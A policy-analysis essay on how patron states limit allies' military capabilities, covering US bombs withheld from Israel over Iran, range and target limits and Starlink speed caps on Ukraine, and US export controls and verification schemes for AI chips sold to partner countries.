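The argument is weaker for later years. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, the former defence minister Ehud Barak said that he and Netanyahu had wanted to attack in 2010, 2011 and 2012. By his account, the army's chief said in 2010 that the army was not ready, two ministers would not go along in 2011, and the timing clashed with a planned exercise with American troops in 2012. Better bombs might have changed the army chief's answer, but they would not have changed the date of the exercise. From 2015 an international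 agreement also limited Iran's uranium enrichment, until Trump took the United States out of it in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits.

Israel still lacked the GBU-57 when it attacked in 2025, so other changes must explain the timing. In 2024 it had badly weakened Hezbollah, whose rockets were Iran's main means of retaliation, and destroyed much of Iran's long-range air defence. The American refusals probably helped to put off a strike in 2008. After that, they were one obstacle among several, and nobody knows how many years they delayed an attack.

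### Did they make any difference to the war?

Israel went to war with Iran without the bombs the United States had kept for itself, much as Egypt went to war in 1973 without the bombers it had wanted. But Israel could not destroy Fordow by itself, so for nine days Trump could decide whether anyone would try to destroy it.

In March 2012 Obama said that he would prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and that he did not bluff, which came close to promising that the United States would strike Iran's nuclear sites itself. American aircraft eventually bombed them, though Israel had largely chosen the date.

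The missing bombs had less to do with Israel's restraint in 2026. Trump's warning in June and the reported refusal in November both concerned help in defending Israel. American ships and ground batteries had helped to shoot down Iranian missiles in 2025, and Israel wanted that help again. An ally that can strike its enemy but cannot stop all the missiles fired in return still depends on its patron. However, a patron that carries out a threat to withhold that help leaves its ally's cities exposed.

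Israeli politics also played a part in November. Netanyahu had lost his majority, and his rival Gadi Eisenkot opposed attacking outside a wider American-led effort, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says New Israeli Strikes on Iran 'Would Certainly Make Sense'*. Trump was therefore restraining a caretaker prime minister whose likely successor had doubts about attacking alone.

### Could withholding a weapon encourage a war?

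An ally that can start a war but cannot finish it may attack in the hope that its patron will finish it. An invented example shows when this would make sense. Suppose the ally values destroying the shallow sites at 30 and the buried site at a further 70, while the war would cost it 50. With the big bomb it gains 30 + 70 − 50 = 50, so it attacks. Without the bomb or any help it loses 20, so it does not. If it thinks there is a chance q that the patron will bomb the buried site, then:

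expected gain = 30 + 70q − 50

The ally expects to gain from attacking once q exceeds about 0.29. At q = 0.5 it expects to gain 15, and the patron may end up joining the war to finish the attack. Withholding the bomb therefore prevents an attack only if the ally thinks rescue unlikely. It never makes the ally keener to attack than it would be with the bomb, because 70q cannot exceed 70, but it can turn a war the ally might have fought alone into one that depends on the patron.

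Withholding the bombs can also bring a war forward. Barak warned in 2011 and 2012 of a "zone of immunity", the point at which Iran's sites would be too well protected for Israeli bombs to stop the programme. American officials thought they could wait longer, partly because their bombs reached deeper. An ally with weaker weapons has an earlier deadline for attacking, and each year of delay, even for successful diplomacy, brings that deadline closer unless the enemy also stops digging. The patron can remove this motive to attack early only by persuading the ally that the patron will strike later if necessary.

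Some of this fits June 2025. Leiter said openly that the operation required destroying Fordow, and Israel lacked the bomb to do it. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *The Case for 'Coercive Restraint' in U.S. Relations* argues more generally that weaker allies may escalate a conflict to keep the United States engaged, and that Washington should attach conditions to its military aid. But nobody has produced a record of Israel deciding to attack in order to bring the United States in, and Israel had other reasons to act while Iran was weak. Trump also waited until Israeli aircraft had suppressed much of Iran's air defence, which made the American raid far less dangerous. He seems to have taken an opportunity that Israel created, which falls short of entrapment.

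Rubio's remarks in March 2026 come closer to describing entrapment, but through a different mechanism. He worried that Iranian missiles would hit American troops after an Israeli attack. Giving Israel B-2s would not have protected those troops, and Iran might have been even more likely to blame the United States for an attack that used them.

Trump's choices can also change how much help Israel expects next time. American bombers joined Israel's war in 2025 after it had begun, and the two countries attacked together in 2026, which should have raised Israel's estimate of q. His threat that June to leave Israel on its own should have lowered it. In November, some White House officials suspected that Netanyahu was trying to manoeuvre Trump into a joint strike. They compared this with Israel's 2025 attack on Hamas leaders in Qatar, when they believed Netanyahu had been deliberately vague to avoid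 a veto. On 4 December Trump said that renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once a new government was in place (CBS News' *Live Updates*). He did not approve an operation or say whether American forces would take part.

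## Ukraine, 2022 to 2026: range limits on a state under invasion

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's Western backers worried that the war would widen, rather than that Ukraine would start one. They feared that Russia would attack a NATO country or use a nuclear weapon if missiles they had supplied landed on Russian soil. The United States therefore limited how far Ukraine could strike and what it could hit, while sending it tens of billions of dollars' worth of other weapons.

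Ukraine had no alliance treaty with the countries arming it. Lanoszka and Becker (2023), in *The art of partial commitment*, describe arms as an imperfect substitute for a treaty, and one that appealed to NATO members because it let them help without fighting. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, even Ukraine's strongest supporters adjusted their aid to the risk of escalation, though their worry about escalation was fading by 2021.

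In the earlier cases, a patron tried to keep its ally below the attack threshold. In Ukraine, the main concern was a different threshold, the point at which Russia would retaliate against the West. Only Russia's leaders knew where that point was, and they had good reason to make it sound low.

### Rockets, launchers and target data

The first American HIMARS launchers reached Ukraine in June 2022. Each launcher can carry six guided rockets or one ATACMS, the ballistic missile that the United States later offered Taiwan. Washington sent only the rockets, and Ukraine promised not to fire them into Russia. That December the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered the launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS, even if Ukraine obtained some from another country. This was a technical lock, like the ones on American warheads in West Germany, so it did not depend on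 Ukraine keeping a promise.

Longer-range weapons followed in stages, and the United States sent the shorter-range version of ATACMS before the longer-range one.

| Weapon | Approximate range | When Ukraine got it |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided rockets for HIMARS** | 80 km | June 2022 |
| **Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile** | Over 250 km | May 2023 |
| **ATACMS, older version with cluster bombs** | 165 km | October 2023 |
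| **ATACMS, longer-range version** | 300 km | Spring 2024 |
| **Tomahawk, an American cruise missile** | 1,600 km | Refused in October 2025 |

Under a separate rule on targets, Ukraine could fire Western missiles at Russian forces in Crimea and other occupied land, but not across its internationally recognised border. The peacetime limits on South Korea's missiles had instead restricted which missiles the country could own.

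Ukraine also relied on American satellites to find distant targets and plan routes around air defences. This gave Washington some say over Ukraine's use of Storm Shadow missiles, although Britain and France made them. In September 2024 President Vladimir Putin argued that Ukraine could not fire such missiles without NATO's satellite data and personnel, so permission to hit Russia with them would put NATO countries at war with Russia.

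### Permission given and withdrawn

On 10 May 2024 Russian troops attacked the Kharkiv region from Russian territory, where the target rule had barred Ukraine from firing its American rockets at them as they gathered. The rule had left Ukraine below its self-defence floor on that stretch of the front. At the end of the month President Joe Biden let Ukraine fire the rockets at Russian forces just across the border, but still excluded ATACMS. The United States and Britain had not authorised long-range strikes by 21 September, according to Space War's *Zelensky to press US on long-range missile strikes inside Russia* (2024).

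Biden agreed on 17 November 2024 to let Ukraine fire US missiles deeper into Russia, after North Korean troops had joined Russian forces in the Kursk region. Ukraine had seized part of Kursk that August without telling Washington beforehand. Robertson (2024), in *US allows Ukraine to fire deeper into Russia ahead of Kursk battle*, called Biden's decision the latest of several White House reversals over weapons and their use. Arhirova and Novikov (2024) reported in *Ukraine fires US-made longer-range missiles into Russia for first time* that Ukraine's first ATACMS strike in Russia came as Putin formally lowered his country's threshold for using nuclear weapons.

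President Donald Trump showed how quickly the United States could tighten the limits. After quarrelling with President Volodymyr Zelensky in the Oval Office, he stopped arms deliveries on 3 March 2025 and intelligence sharing two days later. Both resumed on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. Russia retook much of the Ukrainian-held part of Kursk during the pause, but it was already cutting Ukraine's supply roads there, so the pause was at most one cause. Losing intelligence can weaken an army sooner than losing arms deliveries, because target data goes out of date within hours or days, while the army can keep firing shells it has already received.

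Later that spring the Pentagon quietly began to review individual strikes. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the final say over each use of ATACMS inside Russia, and that officials had refused at least one request, although the November 2024 permission was still formally in force. By October the power to approve strikes had reportedly passed to the American general commanding in Europe. Ukraine then hit a plant in Bryansk with Storm Shadows, and in November it announced that it had fired ATACMS into Russia again.

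Ukraine had meanwhile asked for Tomahawks, which could reach well beyond Moscow. After tense talks at the White House on 17 October, Lytvyn reported in *Трамп не планує надавати Україні ракети Tomahawk* (2025) that Trump did not plan to supply them. A sale would also have been hard to carry out, because the US Navy fires Tomahawks from ships and submarines and Ukraine had no suitable launcher. Training would have taken at least six months, according to Kommersant, so Americans would have had to be more involved.

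Trump did approve another long-range weapon. In August 2025 his administration agreed to sell Ukraine 3,350 ERAMs, cheap air-launched cruise missiles with a range of about 460 kilometres, for $825 million, according to UNN's *The United States is preparing more than 1,000 new ERAM cruise missiles* (2026). In June 2026 the conditions for firing them deep into Russia were still sensitive, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Tři tisíce střel pro Moskvu*. In November 2026 the US Air Force was looking for companies to build over 1,000 more for Ukraine.

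### Starlink near Crimea

A company imposed one of the earliest limits. Ukraine's army had relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since the first weeks of the war. In September 2022 Ukraine used Starlink to steer boats filled with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea. The boats lost their connection and washed ashore.

Musk said that he had refused an emergency request to extend coverage to the area near Crimea, where it had never been on. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk first said that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there, but Isaacson accepted Musk's correction. Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. By Isaacson's account, Musk feared that Russia would answer an attack on the fleet with nuclear weapons.

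This had much the same effect as a range limit, although no government is known to have asked for it. Ukraine had no treaty, aid budget or ambassador to bargain through and could only appeal to Musk. Over the next two years Ukraine hit the fleet repeatedly with other naval drones and with Storm Shadows, and Russia moved most of its larger ships away from Sevastopol. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, which counts against Musk's forecast, though he made it when Russia's army was retreating and many officials in Washington shared his fear.

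In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for part of Ukraine's Starlink service, and Ukrainian units later received Starshield, the military version. In October 2026 Musk wrote that using commercial Starlink for offensive action would be improper but that the American government controlled Starshield, according to Do Rzeczy's *Polecenie ograniczenia działalności Starlink na Ukrainie pochodziło z Białego Domu*.

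### Weapons that needed no permission

Ukraine had built missiles and aircraft in Soviet times, and it responded to the limits by building its own long-range weapons. The figures below come from makers and officials, who have reason to overstate them.

| Weapon | Claimed range | Warhead |
|---|---|---|
| **Liutyi drone** | Over 1,000 km | About 50 to 75 kg |
| **FP-1 drone** | 1,600 km | 60 to 120 kg |
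| **Long-range Neptune cruise missile** | 1,000 km | About 260 kg |
| **Flamingo cruise missile** | 3,000 km | 1,150 kg |

Ukraine's government planned to produce 30,000 long-range drones in 2025. That August Fire Point, which makes the FP-1 and the Flamingo, said it was building about 100 FP-1s a day at roughly $55,000 each. At that rate, it would take 34 days to build as many drones as there were missiles in the first ERAM order. A Tomahawk costs about $3.6 million, according to Aktuálně.cz, as much as about 65 FP-1s. Flamingo production was slower, at about one a day, though Fire Point hoped to reach seven a day by October. Observers had confirmed only a few Flamingo launches by that autumn.

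The drones are slow and carry small warheads. They can set fire to a refinery, where the fuel does much of the damage, but they do little to a bunker or a strong bridge. A missile that arrives within minutes is also far better for hitting aircraft before they take off.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia in lorries and launched from beside the bases. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials thought the number was closer to 20, with about ten destroyed. Ukraine had not told Washington in advance, and no limit on missile range would have stopped the attack, because the drones had only a short distance to fly.

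The campaign against refineries has done more lasting damage. On 3 December 2026 FP-1 drones struck the Taneco refinery, over 1,000 kilometres from the front, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine and Russian Resistance Strike One of Russia's Largest Oil Refineries*. In the autumn, 20 days of Ukrainian attacks disrupted or stopped work at 15 of Russia's 35 major refineries. Crude processing fell from 700,000 tonnes a day to about 400,000, according to industry sources who spoke to Reuters, cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine strikes major Russian oil refinery in Tatarstan, General Staff says*.

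In July 2026 Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said Ukraine no longer needed other countries' permission to strike deep inside Russia, RBC-Ukraine reported. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian reserve air force officer who works in the arms industry, believed home-built weapons had also loosened the American limits. He told 24 Kanal, in *ЗСУ могли вперше застосувати новітні американські ракети ERAM*, that the United States still barred Ukraine from using many types of weapon on Russian territory but had begun to offer more because it now saw a competitor.

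Ukraine was not fully independent, however. European governments paid for many of the drones, which contain foreign parts. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence had for months been helping Ukraine plan attacks on Russian refineries. This intelligence was harder for Ukraine to replace than the American missile.

### Diesel, missile warnings and a speed limit

A year later Washington wanted the refinery strikes to stop. As recently as July 2026, Trump had said they could help end the war (Katola, *Trump demanded Zelenskyy stop hitting Russian refineries*, 2026). That month the strikes led Russia to ban diesel exports, according to PBS News' *Trump calls on Ukraine to halt strikes on Russian diesel* (2026). Diesel prices were rising worldwide before the American midterm elections. The American war with Iran caused most of the pressure on diesel prices, according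 to Schneid's *Trump Wants Ukraine to Stop Striking Russian Refineries* (2026), but on 13 September Trump publicly asked Ukraine to stop the strikes.

Cyprus Mail's *Zelenskiy* (2026) reports that Zelensky said he would halt the attacks if Russia stopped hitting Ukrainian power stations. An official told Axios that Ukraine had ignored about six American requests, according to UNN's *The United States threatened to leave Ukraine without intelligence* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to cut intel sharing, arms shipments to Ukraine* reports that American officials then threatened to end intelligence sharing and the scheme through which European governments buy American weapons for Ukraine.

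Washington was trying to control weapons it had not supplied by threatening to withhold help that Ukraine needed to protect its cities. According to Focus' *Без розвідданих та Patriot*, American intelligence locates Russia's missile launchers and warns of attacks, and the European scheme pays for the interceptors for Ukraine's Patriot air defences. Trump had used the same kind of threat on Israel that June.

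On 11 October Trump announced an "energy ceasefire", which surprised both sides. Ukraine says it stopped striking refineries for three days, which Russia denies. Zelensky complained that Ukraine received no warning of the 16 ballistic missiles Russia fired in that period. According to Sky News Arabia, Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the United States had stopped sharing intelligence and blamed a software fault. "It was not a technical problem, it was the will," Zelensky said in an interview quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian refineries as Zelenskiy says 'we're done'* (2026). Hegseth had also left transfers of Patriot interceptors unapproved. By 15 October Ukrainian drones were hitting refineries again.

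Meanwhile, on the night of 13 October, Starshield began to cut off anything moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). The limit was lifted on 24 October, as Ravid reported in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026), but it was back by mid-November. By the end of that month it applied only over Russian-occupied land, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

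Ukraine could not tell whom it had to persuade, because nobody has admitted ordering the limit. Musk says Washington sets it, while Rubio says Musk does. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) traced the October order to the White House, but a senior official denied that Trump had asked for it, according to enikos.gr's *Reuters* (2026). A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint as *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, reported that Musk gave the order. The timing makes a political motive plausible.

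Some of the drones fly at about twice the permitted speed. A drone crossing 100 kilometres of defended territory takes about 19 minutes at 320 kilometres an hour and 38 at 160. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent survive the faster flight. If the danger per minute stays the same, only 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7) survive the slower one. Ukraine would then need about two drones for each one that gets through, instead of 1.4. The increase may be larger, because a slow drone is also easier to hit. Pilots told the Journal that they now needed more drones for the same result.

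The speed limit was a poor way to stop the refinery strikes, because Starshield does not work over Russia and Ukraine steers its refinery drones by other means. The limit hampered midrange strikes on Russian supply lines in occupied Ukraine, and at first also the interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered drones. Yet on 17 November, while the limit was in force, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told Ukraine's backers to concentrate on the front line and on "associated midrange strikes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges Ukraine backers to prioritize front-line gear* (2026).

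Ukraine has not found a full replacement for SpaceX's satellites. Some units use an Israeli provider, mobile phone networks or drones that relay radio signals, but all have serious drawbacks. Factories can produce drones by the thousand within a couple of years, but a network of thousands of satellites takes far longer to build.

### Did the limits prevent escalation?

The case for the limits was strongest in the autumn of 2022, when, according to Bob Woodward's book *War*, American intelligence put the chance of Russia using a battlefield nuclear weapon at about 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops near Kherson. A government that believes such an estimate has good reason to withhold missiles that could reach Russian command posts. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon or openly attack a NATO country.

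Biden's defenders can add that gradual loosening made each step easier for Moscow to tolerate. The two main permissions followed Russian moves, the attack on Kharkiv and the arrival of North Korean troops, so Washington could present each as a response. Washington could also see how Russia reacted to each step before taking the next.

Russia responded to the November 2024 decision by firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the city of Dnipro two days after the first ATACMS strike. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but carried none this time, and Russia warned the United States about half an hour beforehand. Putin also claimed the right to strike countries whose weapons hit Russia, but he did not act on it. The response looks more like a warning to the West than the start of a wider war.

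Critics point out that Ukraine has since attacked nuclear-capable bombers and much of Russia's oil industry without bringing about the war that Washington feared. But most of those attacks used Ukrainian weapons, and Putin's stated objection was to NATO's part in the strikes. The ATACMS strikes are therefore better evidence of how Russia responds to Western missiles. Even so, they took place while Russia was advancing, and it might have responded differently to the same missiles in 2022, when its front was collapsing. Russia also had other reasons to avoid nuclear weapons, such as China's public opposition and American threats of retaliation.

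Colby made a newer version of the escalation argument in November 2026. He said that deep strikes, especially on civilian targets such as the warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries, had probably hardened Russian resolve and made the Kremlin more willing to escalate. He also said that Ukraine should not have to fight "with its hands tied behind its back", according to Kyiv Independent's *Germany, UK push back after US criticizes Ukraine's deep strikes into Russia*. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, called such criticism of the strikes "quite a stupid thing", according to Hindustan Times' *US tells Ukraine's backers deep strikes don't work*. His British counterpart, Wes Streeting, said the strikes had bought time and saved lives. None of the three gave evidence that would settle the matter.

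### What they cost Ukraine

During Ukraine's failed counter-offensive in the summer of 2023, Russian attack helicopters destroyed many Ukrainian armoured vehicles. Some flew from Berdiansk, just beyond the range of Ukraine's HIMARS rockets. When the first ATACMS missiles arrived that October, after the offensive had stalled, Ukraine hit that airfield and another at Luhansk in one night and said it had destroyed nine helicopters. Earlier delivery might not have saved the offensive, because minefields and a shortage of air cover also held Ukraine back. But both airfields were in Ukraine, so the ban on hitting Russia was no reason to delay sending the missiles.

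The long public debate also gave Russia time to prepare. In 2024 American officials argued that permission to fire ATACMS missiles into Russia would achieve little, because Russia had already moved out of range most of the aircraft that dropped glide bombs on Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, replied that more than 200 other military sites remained within range. Aircraft based farther away also have to fly longer for each attack, which helps the defender somewhat.

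The delay did Ukraine limited harm because the United States had few ATACMS to spare. An American official told the Associated Press that Ukraine had used up its supply by late January 2025, about ten weeks after the United States gave permission. Earlier approval would have let Ukraine choose better targets, but a few dozen missiles would not have stopped the Russian army.

The delay at Kharkiv is harder to justify. Russian units were gathering for an invasion a few kilometres from the border, and Ukraine already had rockets that could reach them. Washington gave permission to fire at targets across the border three weeks after the attack began, and Russia did not retaliate against NATO.

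## Limits on partner countries' AI chips, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the United States announced ceilings on the AI computing power that most countries could buy. The ceilings applied to Poland, Israel and Singapore, among others. The Trump administration dropped them before anyone had to comply. In November 2026 it put narrower limits on five partner countries, including Thailand, a treaty ally.

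Both rules aimed mainly to keep American chips, and the computing they do, away from China. Washington was not worried that Poland or Thailand would start a war, so the rules provide no evidence on whether a chip limit would stop an ally from acting alone. They did run into practical problems that any cap on an ally's AI would also face.

### What there is to count

Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. A finished model is too, because its weights, the numbers set during training, are a large file. Computing power comes from physical chips, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three properties that make it easier to govern. A large training run uses so much equipment and electricity that outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply the chips. Computing power also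 comes in units that a regulator can add up.

Manufacturing is also concentrated. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the business. American export rules cover chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can block the sale of an Nvidia chip that has never been in the United States.

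The rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

A faster chip uses up more of a TPP ceiling, so a buyer cannot get around the ceiling by ordering fewer, faster chips. However, TPP leaves out memory speed, which often matters more than processing speed when running a trained model.

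### Fifty thousand chips for a country

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls within the Commerce Department, set out the January 2025 limits in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The limits, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups.

| Group | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Favoured** | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No national ceiling, and generally no licence if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules |
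| **Middle** | Every other country outside the restricted group | Licences for large orders, up to a national ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 |
| **Restricted** | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Licences normally refused |

The bureau said it chose the favoured countries because their governments worked to prevent diversion and their companies would use advanced AI to serve security interests shared with the United States. The list included South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, whose weapons Washington had once limited, but not Israel.

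In H100s, the ceiling works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

A middle-group country could therefore have about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's faster B200s. Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 H100s at a single site in Memphis in 2024.

A country that used all 50,000 chips for one 90-day training run, at an average of 40 per cent of their top speed, would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The rule also required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, so such a run would have been just large enough to produce a model that Washington wanted to control. In practice, many companies and universities would have shared the chips.

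The bureau also built several exceptions into the ceiling:

- A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its ceiling raised by up to 100 per cent.
- A company that passed a security review received its own allowance in each country, outside the national ceiling. The allowance rose from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.
- A small buyer could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
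- An approved company from a favoured country could build data centres in the middle group, but could put no more than 7 per cent of its computing power in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.

The bureau set the company allowances to keep each company's clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models. This part of the rule most resembles a capability cap, because it deliberately kept partners below the American level. But the bureau said it worried that someone might steal or divert the most advanced technology, even in an allied country. It put no new limits on using American models over the internet, so partners could still use the best models without being able to train their own.

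### Allies in the middle group

The middle group included nineteen NATO members, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, as well as Switzerland, India, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies. On the day of the announcement, two senior members of the European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. They wanted every EU country to be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland, which spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member, also protested.

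Few of these countries were close to owning 50,000 H100s, so the ceiling would have constrained most of them only later, if at all. They objected more to the ranking, which made a data centre in Warsaw look riskier to investors than one in Berlin. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would turn to China for chips. Microsoft had an interest in saying this because it wanted to sell them computing power, but allies do look for other suppliers, as South Korea did for its missiles.

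On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry, partners and allies. When it announced the rescission, the bureau also tried to discourage switching to Chinese chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, it warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models, risked breaking American export law.

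The rule then remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, whether the May press release counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies were also unsure which older controls still applied. The bureau had to explain that companies still needed licences to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms in other countries (Holland & Knight, 2026). It formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026.

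### What the Gulf states agreed to

With no ceilings in force, Washington negotiated with the Gulf states one deal at a time. The United Arab Emirates had the money and electricity for very large data centres, as well as close business ties with China. Microsoft had set a pattern in 2024 by investing $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, which agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

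During Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. American companies would run its data centres. The Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to guard against diversion, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

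In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. Each of these chips has at least twice the TPP of an H100, so each company's allowance was larger than the national ceiling in the Diffusion Rule.

These terms limited who ran the computers more than how many there were. An American company in Abu Dhabi has to obey American law and can lose a great deal at home if it does not, so Washington has some control over the chips even after they leave the country. This is a form of use control, and it depends on the American company continuing to run the computers. Washington has less control over the chips that G42 and Humain own themselves, which probably explains why it attached reporting requirements to them and released them in limited numbers.

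### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy America's best chips could still rent computing time on them from a data centre in a country that could import them, such as Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across South-East Asia. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips into China.

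The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It was meant to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to its text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another restricted country. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this is about 750 H100s.

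At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the trigger is far below the scale of the largest training runs. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company might rent slightly less than the limit from each of many unconnected data centres. The bureau would then have to discover that the customers were related.

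The control also continues after the sale. A data centre that already has its chips needs permission to take on a large Chinese customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. A supplier must check who owns the data centre's customers, and if the data centre will not say, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

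The bureau also claims that an older control already covered data centres where a restricted company was the main user. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past arrangements contestable, and The Straits Times reports that such renting was legal until the new rule. Companies that thought they had followed the rules may face penalties, which could make them more wary of relying on American chips.

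A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion unusually likely. The bureau decides case by case, considering each country's export controls and cooperation. Recipients headquartered in the United States need no licence, but their suppliers must report monthly. Microsoft or Google can therefore import chips into Singapore more easily than a local competitor can.

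Singapore and Malaysia first responded by cooperating. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply. Both governments had good reason to help, because Washington could also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerated evasion, and neither had another source of chips as good as Nvidia's.

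Neither the 12 million TPP trigger nor the country licences restrict what a Singaporean company does with chips it has lawfully bought for itself. A partner could satisfy Washington by keeping every chip at home and turning away every Chinese customer, then use the same chips to develop cyberweapons. A limit meant to stop a partner's own attacks would have to cover all the partner's computing, including its government's, and inspectors would have to learn what that computing was for. Singapore has offered to show American officials where its chips are and how companies use them, but getting it to do the same for military computing would be much harder.

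### Finding the chips

Counting chips at the port is easier than tracking them afterwards, and even an inspector who finds every chip in its rack may not learn who is renting it. American officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, more than a year before the new rule.

An inspector can also be fooled about the chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker. According to prosecutors, the men helped to smuggle servers to China and set up dummy machines with copied labels and serial numbers for the inspection. One allegedly pretended to work for the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend switching machines on and checking the credentials of everyone present. They also suggest asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice,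 which an owner cannot do if the chips are in China.

The bureau has few inspectors for the number of chips it would have to check, so researchers have proposed making chips report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, which the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it. The server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

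distance ≤ speed of signal × delay ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 5 milliseconds normally places the chip within 500 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore would need at least 30 milliseconds to get a reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, even if the signals travelled at the full speed of light. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing its key.

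Avellar and Grunewald think such checks could begin within about a year. The checks would reveal little while chips sat unplugged in a warehouse, and they would have done nothing about Megaspeed's rental of chips outside China to a customer in China.

### Chips that stop working without permission

Stronger proposals would build the limit into the chip. With an expiring licence, the chip needs a code at regular intervals and stops or slows down if the code does not arrive. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. This resembles the coded locks on American warheads in West Germany, but hospitals and banks may need the chips every day, whereas nobody expected to use the warheads in peacetime.

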